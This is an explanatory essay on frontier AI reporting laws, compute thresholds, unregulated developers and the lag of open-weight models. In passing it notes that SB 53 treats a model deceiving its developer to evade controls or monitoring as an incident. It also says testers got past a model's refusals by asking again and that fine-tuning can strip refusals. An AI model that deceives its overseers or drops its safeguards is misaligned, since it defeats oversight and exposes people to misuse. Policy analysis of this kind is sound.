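# Reporting duties for developers of large AI models: the arguments for and against, and the problem of actors outside the rules

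## What the rules require and whom they cover

Since 2024, several governments have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they handle the models' dangers and to report serious incidents. Critics object that these laws bind only the firms that would have behaved well anyway and don't affect foreign, hidden or criminal developers. Supporters reply that no government can manage a technology with both civilian and harmful uses if only its developers know what it can do.

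The laws concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models are a *dual-use technology*, like uranium enrichment and pesticide chemistry, because a model that debugs a bank's software can also find the flaw that lets a thief into it. The most capable models change over time, so legislators need a more stable criterion for a statute. Most have chosen the amount of computation used to train the model.

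### Measuring a model by its training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, a computer passes text through the model in small pieces called tokens and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Each multiplication or addition along the way is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the sum over the whole of training is the model's *training compute*. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

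training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to compute the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. This figure is the total number of operations, not the number per second. If 30,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they reach 10^26 in about 96 days. Half as many chips would take twice as long, and the law treats the two cases alike. Commentators often confuse the total with the speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the unit as operations per second.

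A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It is convenient mainly because a developer can work out its training compute from its own budget before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Training compute has also tracked ability closely enough for a threshold to identify a handful of very large firms, though it remains a proxy and some capable models fall below the threshold.

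Legislators use training compute thresholds in different ways. California includes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its definition of a frontier model. The European Union presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. American states also consider the developer's revenue, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford a compliance department.

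### Four kinds of intervention

If a developer tests its new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, what happens next depends on the kind of rule the developer is subject to.

A developer that has made only a *voluntary commitment* is expected to do what it promised, and loses some reputation if it doesn't. A *reporting duty* requires the developer to tell the government or the public what it found, but it may then release the model whatever the findings. A *binding safety standard* forbids the developer to release a model that falls short of a level set by the government. A regulator can punish violations, but no official has to approve the release beforehand. Under *licensing*, the developer may not release the model until an official approves it.

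Much of the public debate over "AI regulation" doesn't distinguish reporting from licensing. Objections to letting officials veto new software don't apply to a law that only requires a report. Supporters who point to the danger of a model still have to show that a report about it would make people safer.

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the politics then shifted against strict rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power and even auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS finds that, across the American states it compared, the heavier bills failed and the bills that mirrored what leading companies already did became law. This finding supports some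 of the critics' arguments, since a law modelled on the habits of the best-behaved firms will not require much of those firms.

### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. All of these developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, and must report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

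The statute's list of critical safety incidents is short, and much that can go wrong with a model falls outside it. The list includes theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

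Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal deployment*, meaning their own use of a model, which may begin months before its public release. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public instead gets an anonymised, aggregated digest of incidents each year, beginning in 2027.

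SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. A small company that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents, though it faces no fine for failing to do so. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so SB 53 goes slightly beyond pure reporting by letting the state enforce rules the company wrote. The fewer commitments a developer makes in its framework, the less it risks being fined for breaking them.

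New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows California's law closely but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some commentary treats it as already in force during 2026. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on one point, requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. According to CSIS, California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York dropped the one in its first draft because of fierce opposition. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

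| Law | Whom it covers | Deadline for serious incidents | Outside audits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Optional | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Optional | 1 January 2027 |
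| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Reports mandatory | Annual, from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | "Without undue delay" | Not mandatory in the Act itself | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The European law requires more than its American counterparts. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents and reduce any systemic risks found. Because this last duty governs conduct, it is close to a binding standard, though a loosely worded one. A voluntary Code of Practice provides more detail and sets shorter reporting deadlines for incidents that cause more severe harm. CSIS judges that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any American state law. The European list of risks includes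 large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American laws cover only mass casualties and very large losses.

The European duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

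### From a federal reporting rule to "de facto licensing"

The United States had a national reporting duty before any state did, and it lasted fifteen months. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the government about their training plans, their security against theft and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold for clusters was a rate, 10^20 operations per second, which may have caused some of the confusion about units. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but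 never finished it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

For the next year the new administration focused on opposing state AI laws, setting up a task force to challenge them in court and asking Congress to override them. Its attitude to frontier models changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold.

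The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was milder. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyberattack capabilities rather than on compute. The test directly measures what officials worry about, while compute is only an indirect measure. However, a developer cannot tell from its own records whether its model is covered, so it has to ask the government.

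Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats the clause as confirmation of a voluntary and collaborative approach. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that events overtook it within weeks.

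In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the events following the order together amount to a licensing system, though none of them creates one alone. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, which it said was at the government's request; its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved the model for general release. In early August officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Conner thinks these steps add up to a licensing system because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. He allows that the action against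 Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but he objects that a president can do such things in secret, without published criteria or review by a court.

In October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

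The administration's opponents share this reading with a think tank on the other side of politics, the Foundation for American Innovation. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary system of preapproval, and treated the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof. The label fits what happened, since a request to hold back, a restricted launch and a clearance twelve days later look like licensing to a developer. It fits the law less well. A writer at Just Security, a legal journal, argued that a compulsory permit would need authority from Congress or an existing statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one without it. A developer that refused a request might therefore win its case, but it would have to risk another export order while it waited.

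While officials were deciding releases one at a time, campaigners were asking for a public standard. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition accepted that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency but argued that it would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check compliance.

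Two weeks later they got another voluntary document. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists among its steps robust internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

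The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the commitments described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even so, the six companies have promised to hire outside auditors a year before Illinois requires it. If they keep that promise, they will have done voluntarily what the legislatures of California and New York decided not to require.

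### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed no frontier AI law. In early 2026 it was looking for a way to replace the state laws, but by the end of the year it had proposals that would leave them in force. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to an explanatory note from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), it would have "federalized" the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. It would also have blocked state regulation of AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill's first version, summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), set uniform national rules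 for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grew with the size of the developer.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's name on it, and there are now two rival bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three. All of them would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what they require a developer to do before the government steps in.

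The revised FRONTIER Act stays closest to the reporting model and sets no binding federal safety standards. It provides for independent organisations to verify developers' claims and for a power to block, held in reserve.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would add standards that models must meet. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the government would set the standards, and its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as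 public deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which in effect would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law in the strict sense. Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. For a critic such as Conner, formalising the practice could even be an improvement if the statute included published criteria and a right of appeal.

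All three bills will lapse if they do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will have to introduce them again in a Congress that Democrats control, under the same president. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

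## Who counts as an unregulated actor

Unregulated actors are outside the rules for different reasons. They include a start-up whose model is too small for the law to cover, a Chinese company that publishes its model for anyone to download, and a thief who copies a model from a company's servers. Critics of reporting duties often treat them as one group, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

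A developer has an *exemption* when the law as written leaves it out. It practises *avoidance* when it lawfully arranges its affairs so that a duty doesn't apply, for example by stopping a training run just short of a threshold. *Evasion* means breaking or hiding from a duty that does apply. A government lacks *jurisdiction* when it has no practical power over the developer, whatever its statute says. A legislature can remove an exemption by amending the law, and careful drafting can make avoidance harder. Governments need investigators and penalties to deal with evasion. Amending the law doesn't fix a lack of jurisdiction, so California couldn't gain power that way over a company whose staff, servers and bank accounts are all in Hangzhou.

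### Seven cases

| Who is outside the rule | Why | What a reporting duty could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A developer below the threshold | Exemption, or avoidance if it stayed small on purpose | Nothing directly; reports from larger firms show what smaller ones may soon be able to build |
| A developer in another jurisdiction | Lack of jurisdiction | Something, if it wants to sell in the regulated market |
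| A covered developer that disobeys | Evasion | Makes concealment an offence that employees can expose |
| A person who modifies an open-weight model | Exemption | A warning from the original developer before it releases the weights |
| A covered developer's uncovered activity, above all internal deployment | Exemption, with room for avoidance | A good deal, since the government already knows the firm |
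| A thief or criminal user of a covered model | Evasion of the criminal law; the AI laws place no duty on them | A report from the developer that they robbed or misused |
| A state's own programme | Exemption at home, lack of jurisdiction abroad | Very little |

Developers can most easily ignore a law when nobody knows which of them it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by academics whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047, warns of "widespread null compliance" when each company decides for itself whether a law applies to it. This happened under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. California still has this weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no register of covered developers, while New York will require large developers to file a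 statement and renew it every two years. California does better on whistleblowers, because it protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and the New York law has no equivalent.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. SB 53 places its duties on whoever used the 10^26 operations to train the model, so this person has no duties under the California law. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than about a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. Often the user doesn't need to modify the model at all. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that the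 Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. A report is therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still change its plans.

When a model is stolen, the duty to report falls on its developer. A Californian developer must report stolen parameters only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a thief who uses a stolen model quietly may never appear in a report. The European Code of Practice is broader, and Kwon and Casper note that its incident reports include "serious cybersecurity breaches" even when the developer never released the model. If a criminal uses a covered model through an ordinary account, the developer has records and can report what it saw, but it has no records of what a criminal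 does with a downloaded model.

National governments are the hardest case. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national-security uses, and no American state can make the Pentagon or China's People's Liberation Army file an incident report. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI systems while they run. Many already have a commercial basis, but Ansari judged none adequate against a capable government that operates the system itself.

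### Internal deployment

A company's most capable model may be one that only its staff can use. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may connect them to the company's code, servers and other models. Because these models are not released to the public, no customers complain about them and no outside researchers probe them for faults. Kwon and Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how the laws and bills of 2025 treat such models and found three gaps.

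It is unclear how far the rules cover models that developers use only internally. California and New York require public reports when a model is released. Large developers must also review their assessments of internal risk before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. The EU's Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that a model used to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for that exemption, though the boundary remains untested. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have barred developers who did not comply from deploying their models. It defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not have applied to models used only inside the company.

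Another gap concerns timing. Legislators took the idea of a compliance check from products released in fixed versions, but staff can alter an internal model every day. Large developers must send the two states summaries of internal risk each quarter, but each company sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model's abilities may be quite different, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose.

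The last gap is that a regulator can demand documents only from a company it knows the law covers, but it needs information from the company to know whether the law covers it. New York's register will identify the companies but not the models they run. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them. In Europe, detailed reports on a model's abilities are due when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures.

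Most of this is exemption, since the heaviest duties begin at release. Companies can also avoid duties, because they decide for themselves what counts as extensive use or a material change. Legislators could close much of the gap by rewriting the duties of firms they already supervise, whereas they have less power over a foreign laboratory. Kwon and Casper concede that a wide definition would burden ordinary research and that companies have real trade secrets to protect, but they argue that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle such secrets.

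### Three invented developers

Real developers can belong to several of these cases at once, or move between them. Imagine three companies called Justunder, Offshore and Copycat.

A hypothetical company in San Jose trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it never wanted a larger model, it is simply exempt from SB 53. If it planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and cut it short to escape the law, it has avoided the law, but California treats both cases the same because developers don't have to explain why a model is small. If the company then spends another 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, which California counts, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the company must report incidents to the state. If it stays silent, it is evading the law. If it sells the model in Europe, it was covered there from the start, because the original training run was already nine times the European threshold.

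Offshore, a hypothetical developer, is based in a country with no AI law. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and posts the weights on a public website. California has no practical way to fine Offshore, which has no people or money there. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", which Kwon and Casper read as a limit on its scope. A Manhattan bank that runs Offshore's model is arguably operating it in New York, so the law might cover Offshore even though no New York court could make it pay. The EU's Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, so Offshore could be evading EU law while only being out of reach of New York's.

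Copycat, also in California, uses *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It buys access to a covered model, asks many millions of questions and trains a small model to imitate the answers. Say that it collects a trillion tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, the answers cost

2 × 10^11 operations per token × 10^12 tokens = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

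Copycat's own training adds 5 × 10^24 operations. Even if a rule counted both amounts, Copycat would be at about a twentieth of California's threshold. It is exempt from SB 53, though it has probably breached its contract with the covered developer by violating the terms of service. The covered developer doesn't have to report the copying either, because Copycat never took the developer's model parameters and has injured nobody.

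### Why training compute is an imperfect boundary

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. If developers learn to spread a training run over many small clusters, monitoring will miss some of the clusters. The danger from models below the threshold is the more immediate problem, and there is already substantial evidence on it.

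Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score and estimates training compute where it can. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2025, took about a fifth as much and scores 146. Epoch describes an 8-point difference as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

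The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows how a very large model can stay so far below the threshold. It has about a trillion parameters but activates only some 32 billion of them for each token, and only active parameters count in the estimate of training compute. With roughly 30 trillion tokens of training text, the total is

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than the European threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. The model scores 148, two points below GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI's 2025 flagship was also below California's threshold.

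Distillation and fine-tuning weaken the boundary further, because a developer can benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Copycat needs little compute of its own, and so does a company that fine-tunes a free open-weight model for one dangerous specialty. A developer can also spend compute on inference, when people use the model. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. For a user who can recognise a correct answer, that is nearly as good as having a much better model. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 with enough compute at inference. None of the threshold regimes he surveys attaches a duty to inference.

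Researchers were debating compute thresholds before the present laws existed. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds fixed in advance were shortsighted. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They proposed compute as a convenient first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger. Tests of the model itself would then determine what the developer must do.

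Specialists now largely accept the filter. Bommasani and colleagues adopted it in June 2025 and advised against using training compute alone. They also cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company, since small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. Three months later California enacted SB 53, whose heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue. In 2026 Ansari still called compute thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Earlier that year, he wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no government had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

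Heim and Koessler's defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a later test can exempt them. It works less well against Hooker's worry about dangerous models below the threshold, since those models never undergo that test. A threshold can identify the companies likely to be first to build a model with a dangerous ability. How much warning that provides depends on how soon other developers do the same.

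### How far behind the open-weight models are

On a broad range of tests, open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for each major open-weight release from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it equalled a Claude model that was 64 days old. The gap widens daily until the next open release, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

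Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar average lag, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was roughly as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. In April it had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to real use.

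Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more to a government than their average lag across all skills. In July, UK AISI measured the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In its main simulated attack, on a corporate network of about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse but cost $1.19 a run. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch's researchers then used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

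The closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and open developers may take longer to match it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, released in July, and found it significantly worse at cyberattack than the newest closed models. All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but as Raschka notes, its developer may have had the same ability in private for some time. A duty to report on internal models would therefore give a longer warning than the published lags suggest.

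American companies already use many of these open-weight models for routine work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises a joint report on the subject that two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published on 20 November 2026. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought one of them would take six months to replace. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so official spending figures are a poor guide to how widely the models are used.

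The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. To that extent, some of these developers resemble Copycat as well as Offshore. An annex on Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, and the Chinese military's cyberspace force suggests that a private developer can also overlap with a state programme. The companies using the models are American and within easy reach of American law, but SB 53 exempts them because they did not train a frontier model.

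American open-weight developers may also escape some scrutiny. The White House's voluntary review of new models does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Unregulated by whom?

Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are outside American rules but are regulated in China. The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has an extensive framework for AI risks and that global rules need not begin with the United States and its allies. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies offering such services to the public to respect "core socialist values" and follow other content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with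 the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

These rules are stricter than California's in one respect, because officials examine a service before the public can use it. But the Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they too have a gap for internal deployment. They also regulate services rather than weights that foreigners download. A voluntary framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee discusses help with weapons and loss of human control, but the binding rules deal mostly with content, discrimination and personal data. A developer can presumably comply with them without satisfying a Western safety tester. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison, and that its safeguards allowed help with developing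 cyberattacks.

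## The argument that reporting rules bind only firms that comply

A common objection to reporting duties is that dangerous actors don't file reports. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Much of the serious risk from advanced AI comes from actors who will not report.
2. A reporting rule can neither find those actors nor compel them.
3. The firms that do report were already careful.
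4. Reporting costs those firms something.

Critics conclude that the rule adds cost without adding safety.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all four premises are true. Suppose a careful firm reports that its new model can break into a common type of hospital server. The firm behaves as it would have anyway, but hospitals that get the warning can repair their servers before a less careful developer catches up. A critic therefore needs a further premise, that nobody else can make good use of the reports. Supporters of California's SB 53 dispute that premise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a means of generating evidence for later policy. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also treats the value of the information as the real test of SB 53.

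### Koonin's three problems

Steven Koonin (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any government can control the development of more capable models, though he does not object to rules on how hospitals or employers use AI. He describes development as a global activity based on published methods and commercially available chips, and he gives three reasons for doubting that governments can control it.

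Koonin calls one difficulty the verification problem. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count uranium, but a model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds. He argues that, from outside, training a model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather. Biological weapons fall in between, because companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. He sees no similar checkpoint for AI, where "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

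Koonin's self-interest problem is that countries keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and abandon them when it requires more. He cites the climate accords of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, and expects worse compliance for AI because a country that held back would lose military as well as economic strength. Outsiders could see whether firms in a democracy were complying but could not check an authoritarian state's secret programme, so an international regime would restrain only the competitors of the states that worry him most.

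The beneficial-applications problem concerns domestic politics. Most countries gave up little they wanted when they renounced nuclear weapons, but a country that restrained AI would give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to demand them back.

Koonin also considers a proposal to supervise AI laboratories the way examiners supervise banks. Banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A laboratory that found supervision intolerable, he writes, "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". He concludes that some approaches to regulation are "not merely futile but counterproductive".

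Koonin nevertheless recommends mandatory disclosure. Laboratories operating in the United States would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations, adversarial tests and incidents, and let a designated government body inspect them in confidence. He also sees merit in letting examiners require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, a power that SB 53 does not give to California. He warns that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater", and that nobody should mistake them for control over developers abroad.

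His recommendation is consistent with his argument because two of his three problems concern restraint. A developer that reports a model's abilities can still sell it to hospitals, and a country that requires the report gives up no military strength. Only the verification problem applies directly to a reporting duty.

Others have used this argument to oppose particular rules. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies" and that China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" (OpenAI, 2025). It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state rules. By August 2026, however, it wanted California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). California was no better able to fine Chinese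 developers than before, so OpenAI evidently no longer considered that difficulty a sufficient reason to oppose state rules.

In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Neil Chilson (2024), head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, complained to a House subcommittee about the burden of reporting, among other things. He objected that President Biden's order relied on a statute for producing defence goods and would mainly produce "reams of filings". Most of his testimony disputed the president's authority to act without Congress, an objection that doesn't apply to SB 53 because a legislature passed it.

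### How much of the risk comes from outsiders

Open-weight models are the best evidence that much of the risk lies outside the rules. They trail closed models in hacking ability by only a few months, and users can easily get past their refusals. A criminal planning to rob a bank has good reason to prefer a model that runs on his own computer and leaves no records with a developer.

Will Rinehart (2025) argues in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that legislators are focusing on the wrong thing, because the real risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to dangerous precursor materials. He also doubts that training a model to behave well does much to stop malicious users. If he is right, even complete reports from every developer would address only a minor part of the danger.

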